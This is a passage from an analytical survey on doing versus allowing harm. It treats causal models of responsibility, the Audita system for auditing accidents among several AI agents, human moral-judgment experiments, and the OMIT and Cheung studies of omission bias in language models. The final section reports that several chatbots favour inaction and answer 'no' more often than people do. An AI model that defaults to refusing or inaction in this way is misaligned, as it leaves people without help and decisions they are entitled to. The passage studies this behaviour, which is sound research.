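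The Shapley value is the usual tool for this division. It treats the agents as joining a group one at a time, in a random order. An agent's share is the probability that the group becomes able to prevent the harm when that agent joins. One bystander is enough for the rescue, so the group of bystanders becomes able to prevent the harm when the first person joins. The poisoners can prevent it only if all three leave the drink alone, so their group becomes able to do so when the last person joins. Each person has a one-in-three chance of joining first and the same chance of joining last, so everyone in both groups gets a share of 1/3.

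| Measure | Each poisoner | Each bystander |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | 1/3 | 1 |
| Counterfactually responsible, if all choose at once | No | Yes |
| Blameworthiness, if each correctly predicts the others and the alternative costs nothing | 0 | 1 |
| Actively responsible | Yes | No |
| Passively responsible | No | Yes |
| Share by the Shapley value | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The Shapley value removes the reversed ranking but doesn't put the poisoners first. Because the shares always add up to 1, each poisoner's share also shrinks as more poisoners join in, which the tort principle rules out. None of these measures contains a variable for whether somebody acted or had a duty to act, so any measure that ranks the poisoners first does so because of how the choices combine.

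### Auditing a group of AI agents

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, add duties explicitly. Their system, also called Audita, investigates accidents involving several AI agents, such as a language model that plans the work in a factory and the robots that carry it out. Each agent signs its messages, cites the messages it is responding to and states what effect it intends. After an accident, the operator specifies the harm, for example that a robot came within half a metre of a person. Audita then

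- discards commands whose effects never reached the harm,
- grades the remaining causes with a version of Chockler and Halpern's measure,
- reruns the system without each cause to check that the risk falls, and
- reports separately which duties each agent had, which it broke, whether its conduct contributed, and how bad the harm was.

An omission gets a variable only if a register of duties required the agent to send a message and the agent did not send it. The gardener who fails to water the flower would therefore appear in the model, but the Queen and three bystanders with no duty would not. Three lifeguards would each appear with a degree of responsibility of 1, and Audita would also report that each had broken a duty. The poisoners would still each get a degree of only 1/3, but Audita would also report that they had broken a duty, provided that the register forbids poisoning.

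In one of Du and Chen's test cases, a sensor detects that a person has entered a robot's work area. The supervising agent has a duty to send a halt command but doesn't, and the robot causes an accident by carrying out an earlier command from another agent. The accident required both the command and the failure to halt the robot, so the equation has the same form as the one for Alice and the bodyguard, and both agents get a degree of 1. But only the supervisor has broken a duty, so Audita classifies only the supervisor as culpable. In the poisoning, by contrast, most people would judge Alice more harshly than the bodyguard.

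In their first experiment, Du and Chen had a team of language models solve school mathematics problems. A planner divided up the work, three solvers produced answers, an aggregator combined them and a verifier checked the result. The researchers introduced faults into three sets of 480 cases and measured how far each method's division of responsibility was from the correct one.

| Method | Average error |
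|---|---|
| A language model asked to name the culprit | 0.589 |
| Removing one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 |
| Audita, with access to the right answers | 0.170 |
| Audita, without access to the right answers | 0.159 |

The "correct" division comes from Chockler and Halpern's measure combined with duties, so the comparison favours a method built on the same ideas. It shows that the other methods miss what the duties add, but it doesn't show that insurers or courts would divide responsibility the same way. The Shapley value also had a lower error than Audita with the smallest language model (0.041 against 0.111).

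Methods that name a single culprit are particularly weak on omissions. In 95–98% of the harmful cases in this experiment, a solver made an error and the aggregator failed to perform a duty that would have caught it, so naming one culprit always left out at least one agent at fault. Du and Chen also examined Who&When, an existing set of 184 recorded failures in which researchers had labelled the culprit. In 58.7% of them, an agent whose role was to check or coordinate the work stayed silent during the decisive error and was not the labelled culprit.

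Du and Chen's second experiment used a simulated factory, with accident types based on 42 public records of robot accidents. Audita made no errors on the five main types, including omissions. Du and Chen then tested it, without further changes, on a new type in which a moving robot hits a maintenance worker because nobody sent the required halt. In all 74 cases, Audita blamed only the missing halt. The method that removes one step at a time blamed the innocent agent that had given the only command. Language models blamed an innocent agent in 67–100% of runs unless the list of suspects included the agent that had failed to send the halt. In 300 further accidents that no agent had caused, Audita blamed nobody, while the language models named a culprit every time, even though the instructions let them answer "NONE".

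Audita's perfect scores are less impressive because they come from a simulation in which the researchers wrote the duties and planted the causes. Du and Chen have not tested it on physical robots. Audita also has to rerun the events, and the time needed roughly doubles with each additional candidate cause, from about 0.9 seconds for eight candidates to about a minute for fourteen. When the agents coordinated 31% of their work outside the record, Audita failed to detect some of the responsibility but did not shift it onto others. On the Who&When recordings, which cannot be rerun, a reduced version identified the right agent 40.8% of the time, slightly less often than language models did.

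The accident records also suggest that the group containing the poisoners' case matters less in practice than the other. Eleven of the 42 accidents involved a missing safeguard that somebody had a duty to provide, and another seven involved machines that started unexpectedly during maintenance. None had the poisoners' structure, in which either of two failures would have been enough to cause the harm. Du and Chen kept that structure in their tests because lawyers and philosophers regard it as a hard case.

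Separating duties from causes also protects agents from being framed. In 600 simulated incidents, an attacker arranged events to make an agent that had followed every rule a genuine cause of the harm, with a degree of responsibility of 1. Audita never classed that agent as culpable, because it had broken no duty. However, this protection depends on the quality of the register. When Du and Chen held the causal facts fixed and changed only the standard of duty, every degree of responsibility stayed the same, but the verdict on who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases.

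## Where do the formal verdicts part from human judgment?

A model's verdicts can match people's judgments because somebody gave it the right labels, such as Audita's register of duties, even if its causal part contributes little. Pairs of cases that share an equation but that people judge differently help separate the contribution of the labels from that of the causal part, since a model that distinguishes the two cases must use something besides the equation. For many of these pairs, the "common judgment" is only what philosophers report, but psychologists have tested some of the cases and compared a few formal models directly with people's answers.

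### Switching off life support

Shelly Kagan imagines a man in a coma who depends on a respirator. In one version, an enemy sneaks into the hospital and removes it. In the other, a doctor switches it off because the ethics committee has decided that he should. As Colombo recounts, Kagan thinks that the enemy does harm and the doctor allows it. Let I be 1 if the patient cannot breathe unaided, S be 1 if somebody stops the respirator, and D be 1 if the patient dies. The equation for both versions is

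D = I ∧ S.

People normally leave respirators running, so the default for S is 0. Setting S to 0 gives D = 0, so the network from the switch to the death is self-contained (it produces nothing deviant when everything inside it takes its default value). Both the enemy and the doctor therefore count as doing harm. Richens and colleagues would get the same result if leaving the respirator on were the default action for both. If clinical policy sets the doctor's default instead, and the policy is to follow the committee, he does no harm, but his default then comes from the rules of his job.

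Colombo applies similar reasoning to a doctor who gives a lethal drug to a patient who has asked for it. Someone who thinks that doctors should only cure people will take not giving the drug as the default, so the doctor does harm by giving it. But if the modeller thinks that a doctor's main duty is to follow the patient's wishes, giving the drug becomes the default and the doctor allows the death. The classification depends on the modeller's view of euthanasia. People may reason similarly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that David Rodríguez-Arias and colleagues found that normative features determine whether people see end-of-life conduct as doing or allowing.

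Jeff McMahan's account needs less moral input. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes it, someone who withdraws a protection merely allows harm if he provided the protection himself and it either needs more from him to keep working or is not yet operating. The doctor's team provided the respirator and has to keep it running, and McMahan lets members of a team act for one another, whereas the enemy provided nothing. The account therefore gives Kagan's verdicts without settling whether euthanasia is right, and a designer could store the facts it needs alongside the equations.

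However, McMahan's account may give the wrong verdict about a hanging. An innocent man stands on a trapdoor with a noose around his neck, and the agent pulls the lever. If the trapdoor belongs to the agent, he has provided what holds the man up and would have to go on providing it, so McMahan's account may imply that he only allows the death. Samuel Rickless counts every removal of a barrier as allowing, but he says that pulling the lever does not remove a barrier, because nothing threatened the man until the lever moved. The equation for the hanging, in which the man dies if the noose is on and the lever moves, has the same form as the one for the respirator, so somebody has to decide that a noose is not yet a threat and that being unable to breathe is.

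Labels based on duty can also class too many people as doing harm. In one of Colombo's cases, a bee stings Bob, who goes into anaphylactic shock, and a nearby doctor has adrenaline but refuses to inject it. Colombo thinks the doctor breaks a strict norm but clearly only allows the death. But if the injection is the default, the network from the refusal to the death is self-contained, so the doctor counts as doing harm, like the bodyguard with a duty to give the antidote.

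The modeller can restore Colombo's verdict by changing a second default so that death is the normal outcome of such a sting. Bob's survival is then deviant, so the network is no longer self-contained and the doctor allows the death. Colombo uses this method for a neighbour who fails to water some flowers, and admits that it is not particularly elegant. It also has the unwelcome consequence that the enemy in the respirator case would only allow the death, since death is the normal outcome for somebody who can't breathe.

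### Killing by keeping still

Bennett's agent suffocates a patient by sitting still on her chest, and Quinn's Henry stays still while dust settles on a circuit and sets off the bomb that kills Bill. If M is 1 when the agent moves and D is 1 when the victim dies, both cases have the equation

D = ¬M.

Hitchcock says that people tend to regard states that require voluntary movement as deviant and states compatible with stillness as defaults. If 0 is the default for M, D takes its deviant value of 1, so both agents count as allowing the death. A program in the event calculus would also count both as omitting to move. These verdicts fit the usual intuition about Henry, but the man on the patient's chest seems to be suffocating her.

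A modeller could make moving the default for the agent on the patient's chest, since people are supposed to get off someone else's chest. But people are also supposed to move if staying still would set off an explosion that hurts someone, and with that default Henry does harm too. The cases seem to differ physically, because the agent's weight compresses the patient's chest while Henry's body contributes no force to the explosion. Adding a variable for the pressure in one case and the dust in the other doesn't capture this, because in both cases the new variable would equal ¬M and D would equal the new variable. A theory of causation as production can distinguish the cases because it follows physical processes. There is some evidence that people respond to such differences. About half the participants in Spranca and colleagues' antenna story thought it worse for the soldier to stay put when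 his own body blocked the message.

Alan Donagan proposed a test that does not mention force. We ask what would have happened if the agent had been unable to exercise his agency, for instance because he was asleep. A sleeping man on the patient's chest would have suffocated her just the same, so this test also makes him passive. Bennett thinks that people use something like it alongside his own count of possible movements. If Henry has to strain against muscle spasms to keep still, Bennett expects people to see his stillness as doing, since both tests would then agree. None of the formal models has a variable for effort, so they would all miss this change in judgment if Bennett is right.

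A single agent can also both create a threat and fail to stop it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman put poison in a teapot this morning, and a man will drink from it this afternoon unless she warns him. If P is 1 for the poisoning and W is 1 for the warning, then

D = P ∧ ¬W.

This is the equation for Alice and the bodyguard. If the default is that no one warns the victim, a woman who now keeps quiet allows the death, and so would a stranger who happened to know about the tea.

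Jason Hanna argues that her silence is neither ordinary allowing nor ordinary doing. If she can either warn the man or save five other people from drowning, it seems that she must warn him, although someone who was only choosing whom to rescue should save the five. But if she can deliver the warning only by driving over an unconscious person, it seems that she may not do so, even if five people are about to drink the tea. If staying silent were the same as killing, she should prefer killing one person to killing five. The equation doesn't record who set the earlier variable. A modeller could easily add that information, but would still have to decide how much weight the morning's act should have in the afternoon.

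### The switch and the footbridge

In both the switch case and the footbridge case, a bystander can save five people from a runaway trolley at the cost of one man's life. Let S be 1 if the bystander throws the switch, P be 1 if he pushes the man off the bridge, "one" be 1 if the one man dies, and "five" be 1 if the five die. The equations are

- for the switch, one = S and five = ¬S,
- for the footbridge, one = P and five = ¬one.

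If the defaults are that nobody intervenes and nobody dies, throwing the switch and pushing are both doings, as Colombo also concludes. Standing still allows five deaths in both cases. The distinction between doing and allowing therefore gives no reason to treat the two cases differently, yet people generally accept throwing the switch and object to pushing.

In Philippa Foot's original trolley case, the driver must, in Foot's view, kill either one person or five, so he can turn the trolley without breaking a rule that puts avoiding killing above saving lives. Judith Jarvis Thomson replaced the driver with a bystander, who must kill one or let five die, and turning the trolley still seemed permissible. Thomson later changed her mind, arguing that somebody who would not turn the trolley onto himself may not turn it onto a stranger either. So even for the bystander case, the easier of the pair,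 there is no settled judgment that a model must reproduce.

The equations for the two cases do differ. Suppose we hold "one" at 0, so that the man somehow comes to no harm. "Five" then becomes 1 if the bystander pushes him, but stays at 0 if the bystander throws the switch. So the man's death is a means of saving the five in the footbridge case and only a side effect in the side-track case. We can see this without choosing any defaults. Programs that automate the doctrine of double effect use tests of this general kind, but they still need a rule that harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect.

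The result also depends on how finely the modeller describes the harm. Let B be 1 if the man's body lands on the track, so that

B = P, one = B, five = ¬B.

If we now hold "one" at 0, the body still stops the trolley and the five survive. In this model, the means is the body's presence and no longer the death. The pusher could therefore claim that he intended to stop the trolley with the man's body but not to kill him, which philosophers call the closeness problem. Colombo adopts William FitzPatrick's answer that an agent cannot intend a state of affairs without intending what it constitutes, either naturally or by convention. Being pushed in front of a moving trolley constitutes being killed. Colombo thinks that people usually infer such intentions from what normally follows from an action. A program would need to know what normally follows before it could find the means.

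The distinction between doing and allowing still matters in trolley cases. Frances Kamm describes a case with five people on each track, where a bystander can turn the trolley from one group to the other and no death would be a means to anything. A program that counted only lives and harm used as a means would rate turning the trolley and leaving it equally. Kamm holds that the bystander clearly must not turn it, which suggests that the usual permission to throw the switch depends on saving more people than one kills.

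### Removing a barrier

Barry, Lindauer and Øverland, in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, tested four stories in which a cart rolls down a hill and injures Tom, who is sitting at the bottom:

- Push: John pushes the cart.
- Stayback: the cart is already rolling, and John does not put a rock in its way.
- Remove: the cart is already rolling, and John takes away a rock that would have stopped it.
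- Interpose: the cart is already rolling, and John puts down a rock that stops Tom from getting out of its path.

For Push, the injury depends only on John's push. The other three stories share the equation

injury = cart ∧ X,

where X is 1 if John leaves the path clear, takes the rock away or blocks Tom's escape. People don't usually put rocks in front of carts, so X = 1 is the default in Stayback and John allows the injury. If leaving rocks alone is the default in Remove and Interpose, John does harm in both, as he does in Push.

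Each story had a culpable version, in which John knows that Tom will be injured and could easily avoid it, and an innocent version, in which he doesn't know and couldn't be expected to. Barry and colleagues recruited 240 Americans online, assigned 30 to each of the eight versions, and had them choose between "doing harm" and "allowing harm". A second group of 240 had "enabling harm" as a third option, and a third group of 240 rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that John should compensate Tom. Each cell below gives the result for the culpable version first.

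| Story | "Doing harm", two options | "Enabling harm", three options | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 83% / 57% | 13% / 53% | 6.17 / 4.87 |
| Stayback | 10% / 7% | 20% / 17% | 4.27 / 2.63 |
| Remove | 63% / 20% | 37% / 63% | 5.87 / 2.50 |
| Interpose | 60% / 40% | 53% / 77% | 6.00 / 2.60 |

With two options, the model's verdict matches the majority's in all four culpable stories. But in the innocent version of Remove, 80% said that John allowed the harm, although he made the same movement with the same effect. The equation has no variable for what John knew. A modeller could reply that an innocent John breaks no norm, so taking the rock away is as normal as leaving it. That would match the majority's verdict, but only by building John's innocence into the default. Earlier work by Fiery Cushman, Joshua Knobe and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, which Barry and colleagues cite, found that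 people are more likely to classify morally bad behaviour as doing harm. But Barry and colleagues acknowledge that in the cart stories, John's foresight may affect people's causal judgments directly rather than through a moral judgment.

The result bears on McMahan's case of the enemy who takes away the jumper's net. Rickless thinks this seems like doing harm only because the enemy is malicious. The drop from 63% to 20% in Remove fits his suggestion, although people were also less likely to call Push doing harm when the agent was innocent. Each version had only 30 readers, so any single percentage could be off by up to about 18 points.

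Barry and colleagues conclude that enabling harm is a third category. In the account that Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland favour, an agent does harm if a complete causal process links a relevant action of his to the harm. He enables harm if there is a relevant action but no complete process, and allows it if there is neither. When participants could choose between "doing", "enabling" and "allowing", "enabling" was the most common answer for Remove and Interpose, but in the culpable version of Remove it beat "doing" by only one vote. A bigger problem for the account is that 53% chose "enabling" for the innocent version of Push, which the account classifies as doing harm because a complete process runs from John's hands to Tom. Some people may use "enabling" as a milder word for contributing to harm without being at fault.

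The compensation ratings support the third category better. People thought a culpable John owed about as much for Remove and Interpose as for Push, but that an innocent John owed no more for those two than for Stayback. They seem to hold someone who pushes a cart partly liable even for an accident, but to hold someone who moves a rock liable mainly if he knew what would happen. A model could represent this with one variable for the complete process and another for knowledge, but neither the but-for test nor a default for John's action would produce this pattern alone.

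Psychologists have also built models of the word "enable" that have no moral content. Barry and colleagues describe one by Phillip Wolff, who showed people animations of a boat, some fans and a cone in a pool. His model predicts that people will say the fans caused the boat to reach the cone if the boat had no tendency to go there and the fans pushed it that way. If the boat was already heading for the cone and the fans pushed it in the same direction, the model predicts people will say the fans enabled it to reach the cone. People's word choices fitted these predictions in several experiments.

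In a rival theory by Steven Sloman and colleagues, which uses causal models, "A enables B" implies that A is necessary for B and that B has other causes. Read literally, this makes Alice only an enabler, because the victim's death also depended on the bodyguard. It also makes John an enabler in Stayback as much as in Remove, though only about a fifth of people said so. Wolff's account of forces would distinguish these two stories from Push more easily than from each other, since John does not push the cart in either. Barry and colleagues note that such theories leave it unclear how enabling differs from merely not preventing.

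### Victims who would die anyway

An overloaded boat is about to sink. If the crew throws the biggest person into the sea, he will die but the other three passengers will live. If it does not, all four will drown. Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues, in *Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure*, compared this with the switch case, using HERA's structural equations. Their equations for the boat are

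- sinks := ¬throw,
- biggest dies := throw ∨ sinks,
- others die := sinks.

In the boat case, the biggest person dies whatever the crew does, while in the switch case, the man on the side track dies only if somebody turns the trolley. Kuhnert and colleagues express this difference with Pareto dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Throwing the biggest person overboard dominates doing nothing, but neither option dominates in the switch case. Kuhnert and colleagues therefore predicted that people would find the boat case easier to decide.

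They also modelled a pregnancy in which treatment would save triplets but kill their mother, while without treatment she would live and the triplets would die. This has the same structure as the switch case, so the two should be equally difficult. Sixty people recruited online compared pairs of dilemmas and said which decision was harder, assuming they wanted to save lives.

| Pair | Harder choice |
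|---|---|
| Pregnancy or switch | 30 chose the pregnancy, 30 the switch |
| Pregnancy or boat | 38 chose the pregnancy, 22 the boat |
| Switch or boat | 44 chose the switch, 16 the boat |

All three results go in the predicted direction, and the last is clearly significant. Kuhnert and colleagues report the second as significant too, but its split of 38 to 22 is borderline, with a p-value of about 0.052 in an exact two-sided test. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how much harder their chosen dilemma was, and the average ratings did not differ significantly within any pair.

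The prediction required only the equations and a value for each life, with no default for what the crew ought to do. It also fits Ritov and Baron's finding that students tolerated more risk from a vaccine that killed only children whom the disease would have killed anyway. But the boat was the only dilemma of its kind that Kuhnert and colleagues tested, so another feature of the story could explain the result. They had also modelled a hijacked plane with the same structure, which would have been a useful second test. People may also find a choice easy without finding it permissible.

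The boat also shows that a model can fit one judgment and miss another. The biggest person's death does not depend on whether the crew throws him overboard, so in the self-contained network account the crew neither does nor allows it. The harm measure of Richens and colleagues gives 0 if doing nothing is the default action. This may help explain why the choice seems easier, but it would be odd to say that the crew had no part in his death. Under Halpern's definition of actual cause, the throw caused his death, because he lives if nobody throws him overboard and we hold fixed that the boat did not sink.

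### Saving people and improving their lives

People's judgments can change with what is at stake, even when the causal structure stays the same. Engelmann and Waldmann, in *Moral Reasoning with Multiple Effects*, described a prime minister, Suzy, who can open a dam and redirect a river towards one tribe. Members of another tribe will then die of thirst. In some versions, the first tribe will die of drought without the water. In others, its members are well and the water will make them healthier. Parallel stories involved animals and plants. The number who benefited was 1, 5, 20 or 100, and ten always died as a side effect.

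The analysis covered 432 people, who each read one of the 24 versions and rated from 1 to 10 how far the action was morally justified. Whether the action saved lives or improved them had by far the largest effect, accounting for about a quarter of the variation in the ratings (η² = 0.25). The number of beneficiaries accounted for only about 6%. When the action saved lives, people found it less justified for one beneficiary than for 20 or 100, but their ratings for 5 and 100 did not differ significantly. A program that counted only deaths would reject killing ten to save five and approve of killing ten to save 100.

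Engelmann and Waldmann explain the ratings with a model of changes in people's states. The value of saving somebody is the gap between being dead and being in a critical condition, plus the gap between that condition and normal health. The value of improving somebody's life is only the gap between normal health and better health. The model adds these values for everyone who benefits and combines them with the loss of the ten who die. An earlier model, by Dale Cohen and Minwoo Ahn, used only how much people valued those involved, so it could not distinguish saving them from making them healthier. Engelmann and Waldmann collected values for the different states in a second experiment and report initial support for their model.

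The new model compares the outcomes with and without the action. The causal structure determines those outcomes, but people have to assign values to them. The model gives a death that Suzy causes no more weight than one she fails to prevent. In Kamm's case with five people on each track, it would therefore rate turning the trolley and not turning it equally, although people are supposed to object to turning it.

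Participants also rated how far Suzy was morally responsible for the deaths. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is 1 in every version, because the deaths depend on her choice alone. The ratings were high, and the number of beneficiaries had no detectable effect on them. But they averaged 8.09 when Suzy saved lives and 9.12 when she only improved them, so a good justification seems to have slightly reduced the responsibility people assigned to her. Engelmann and Waldmann suggest that people try to consider only the side effect but can't fully ignore a strong reason for the action. Chockler and Halpern's formula doesn't include reasons, so it can't reproduce this difference.

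### A moral grammar

John Mikhail, a legal scholar, has tried to derive moral intuitions from structure more directly. He compares the moral sense to the unconscious knowledge of grammar that lets people recognise a sentence as well formed without being able to say why. On this view, the mind parses a story into acts, effects and intentions, then applies rules like those of the law. Kuhnert and colleagues summarise two of his rules. One forbids intentional battery (roughly, as in law, harmful contact without consent) as a means, and the other uses the doctrine of double effect to evaluate battery as a side effect.

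These rules give the usual verdicts on the trolley cases. Pushing the man off the footbridge is battery as a means, so it is forbidden. When the bystander throws the switch, the trolley hits a man who has not consented, but this is a side effect of saving five, so it is permitted. Joshua Greene instead attributes these judgments to competition between an emotional system in the brain and a calculating one. Cushman and colleagues found that few people could justify rating harm as a means differently from harm as a side effect. This finding fits an unconscious grammar, but it fits an emotional reaction just as well.

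A parser could determine from a causal model alone whether a death depended on the agent, whether it was a means to the good result, and whether the victim would have died anyway, provided that somebody had chosen suitable variables. It would also need norms to distinguish the doctor from the enemy at the respirator, and even to recognise battery, since a surgeon and an attacker may make the same cut and only the surgeon has the patient's consent. The two rules also concern contact, so they don't cover a parent who starves a baby. That case requires a further rule about who has to feed whom.

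Other judgments depend on facts that are in neither the equations nor a list of duties, such as whether John knew about Tom, whether the agent's weight was on the patient's chest, and who poisoned the tea. A modeller can add a variable for each fact, but usually learns that the fact matters only once people have disagreed with the model. Disagreement among people is harder to accommodate. In the culpable version of Interpose, 60% chose "doing harm" and 40% chose "allowing harm" after reading the same story, so any rule that gives one verdict per story will mispredict a large minority of the answers. A moral grammar might have settings that vary from person to person, as grammars vary between languages, but researchers would then have to measure a person's settings before predicting that person's answer.

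## Do language models draw the distinction, and can rules or logic correct them?

The formal models all need someone to supply facts that a story leaves out, such as who had a duty to help. A designer could instead train a program on people's verdicts and hope that it picks up the distinction between doing and allowing harm. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of human writing, are now the main example of this approach, but researchers in machine ethics had tried it on a small scale long before.

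### Learning from verdicts

In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim describe a system by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson that learned a rule for healthcare workers. In one of its cases, a patient refuses to take a medicine at the prescribed time, and the program must decide whether to notify an overseer. The medicine would make the patient slightly more comfortable. The Andersons scored each option on three duties: not to harm, to benefit, and to respect the patient's autonomy. Notifying got (0, 1, −2) and not notifying got (0, −1, 2). They took the right answer, not to notify, from the work of medical ethicists.

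The program then searched for a logical rule that fitted the ethicists' answers to many such cases. Under the rule it found, a healthcare worker should challenge a patient's decision if the decision is not fully autonomous and there is either any violation of the duty not to harm or a severe violation of the duty to benefit. The rule therefore treats harming as more serious than failing to help. This asymmetry came from the ethicists' verdicts, and anyone can see it in the rule. But the ethicists' intuitions also determined the scores, so someone had to decide beforehand whether a missed dose harms the patient or merely fails to benefit her.

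Hooker and Kim object that such scores don't carry over to larger cases. Suppose a company could raise its share price by giving false testimony that sends an innocent manager to prison. If each of 10,000 shareholders gains 1 point, the violation of the manager's autonomy has to count for −10,001 to prevent this, although −2 would be enough for a single shareholder. They would rather derive rules from the consistency of an agent's reasons, as Olson's Kantian logic does. One of their rules forbids plans that interfere with other people's plans. Leaving somebody alone would normally pass this test, so the rule seems to draw a line close to the one between acts and omissions. However, a programmer would have to analyse "interferes" further than Hooker and Kim do.

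In 2021, Liwei Jiang and colleagues released Delphi, an early attempt to learn moral judgment on a large scale. It was trained on people's judgments and answered moral questions in ordinary language. Such a system may reproduce the distinction between acts and omissions if people drew it in the examples, but a critic could not find the distinction in any line of the program. The same is true of today's language models, because their behaviour depends on billions of numbers adjusted in training, none of which is labelled as a default value.

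A model's explanation of its answer may be a poor guide to how it reached that answer. In *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to decide whether a given moral perspective supported conduct such as stealing food to feed orphans, opposed it, or did neither. They then checked whether a second model could infer the answer from the first model's written reasoning. Training that rewarded only correct answers gave the highest accuracy, 81.1%, but the second model inferred the same answer in only 77.3% of cases. Training on explanations written by people gave lower accuracy, 78.7%, but more matching inferences, 82.2%. In the mismatched cases that the researchers read, the reasoning weighed several perspectives, which made the answer hard to infer. Even a perfect match would not prove that the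 reasoning had produced the answer, so researchers mostly study how a model distinguishes acts from omissions by changing the question and checking whether the answer changes.

### The same outcomes with the default reversed

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driver who has hit a deer. The deer is badly injured and suffering, and a friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely. In the action frame, the friend waits for the driver's word, and the driver decides whether to have the friend kill the deer. In the omission frame, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the driver decides whether to stop the friend.

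Someone who thinks the deer should die will answer yes in the first version and no in the second, and someone who thinks it should live will do the opposite. Answering no both times lets the deer suffer in one version and die in the other, so it indicates a preference for inaction rather than for either outcome. Answering yes both times indicates a preference for intervening. The two versions have the same possible outcomes and differ only in what happens by default, so the test measures how much a model's answer depends on the default.

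In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 13 moral dilemmas to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct, and to 285 people from a representative sample of Americans (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*). The models endorsed doing nothing more often than people did, whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule. In a later experiment with everyday dilemmas adapted from an internet forum, the models showed a strong omission bias and the human participants did not.

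Cheung and colleagues also used problems in which self-interest conflicts with the good of others, such as whether to quit a job you hate but which helps many people. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time on average when it meant changing nothing.

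The bias does not seem to come simply from learning to imitate human writing. Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained only to predict text did not show the bias, and neither did Centaur, which was trained further on data from psychology experiments. The version that its developer had fine-tuned (trained further) to work as a chatbot showed it strongly. As Dolan reports, Maier concludes that asking people which answers they like is not enough to detect such biases. The comparison covers only one family of models, and other developers may train their chatbots differently.

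### OMIT

Lee and colleagues built a larger test, OMIT, with 218 pairs of scenarios. They started from 680 ambiguous dilemmas in an existing collection and had a language model rewrite each as two frames. Another model then answered every pair in five roles, each based on a school of moral philosophy. The researchers kept a dilemma only if at least one role consistently favoured one outcome and at least one other consistently favoured the opposite.

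In the main experiment, eight models had to answer yes or no without giving reasons. Lee and colleagues later tested five more, the last five in this table.

| Model | No to both | Yes to both | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.550 | 0.009 | 0.440 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.491 | 0.050 | 0.459 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.450 | 0.023 | 0.528 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.298 | 0.046 | 0.656 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.274 | 0.084 | 0.642 |
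| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.165 | 0.014 | 0.821 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.110 | 0.046 | 0.844 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.063 | 0.227 | 0.710 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.252 | 0.023 | 0.725 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.220 | 0.018 | 0.762 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.179 | 0.005 | 0.817 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.119 | 0.147 | 0.734 |
| GPT-4o | 0.060 | 0.087 | 0.853 |

Gemma 3 12B preferred inaction in more than half the pairs. Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in only 6%, but it preferred intervening in 23%, so it was less consistent than Llama 3.1 70B or Qwen 3.5 27B. In each of the three families with two sizes (Gemma, Llama and Qwen), the larger model had less omission bias. Three comparisons are too few to establish a general effect of size, since the models also differ in their training.

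The two closed models in the main experiment, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are well behind the best models of late 2026. Some of the five added models are more recent, but the five don't include the strongest current ones. Their results still give some reason to doubt that omission bias is universal, because GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 each answered yes to both frames more often than no to both.

These rates probably exaggerate how often the bias would appear in ordinary dilemmas, because Lee and colleagues selected contested ones. The first eight models answered no to both frames in 30% of the selected pairs on average, but in only about 17% of a random sample of all usable pairs. OMIT also has no human results, so the table does not show whether any of these models has a stronger bias than people.

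### What the prompts changed

Lee and colleagues tried four prompts that might reduce the bias. These are the averages for the eight original models:

| Prompt | No to both | Yes to both | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer yes or no | 0.300 | 0.062 | 0.637 |
| Think step by step first | 0.140 | 0.143 | 0.717 |
| Answer, argue for the opposite, answer again | 0.404 | 0.053 | 0.543 |
| Answer, imagine the default reversed, answer again | 0.567 | 0.013 | 0.420 |
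| State a moral principle, then apply it | 0.207 | 0.111 | 0.682 |

Prompting models to imagine the reversed default increased their bias, which is surprising because the prompt almost describes the test. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that first commits to inaction may use its later reasoning to justify that answer. Both prompts that increased the bias asked for a tentative answer first.

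Prompting the models to think step by step reduced omission bias in all eight, but part of the reduction came from models switching to yes in both frames. Llama 3.1 70B gave consistent answers in 84% of pairs without this prompt and only 75% with it. Stating a principle helped six of the models, but it raised Llama 3.1 8B's rate of omission bias from 0.491 to 0.896. A designer would need to test either prompt on the particular model before adding it safely.

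Mentioning a principle doesn't guarantee consistency either. Lee and colleagues examined 517 cases in which a model had answered no to both frames and then thought step by step. In 270 the answers became consistent, in 174 they stayed the same, and in 73 both changed to yes. The models used moral language, such as references to duty or justice, in about 61% of the cases that became consistent and about 62% of those that changed to yes on both frames.

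### Inaction or the word "no"

In every OMIT question, "no" means inaction, so a model that simply tends to say no would appear to have omission bias. Cheung and colleagues found such a tendency by asking both whether someone was wrong to do something and whether they would be wrong not to do it. 404 Media reports that the gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 in the four models.

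Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgments were highly sensitive to details such as whether the options were labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)". They argue that this sensitivity undermines earlier conclusions about what models judge to be right.

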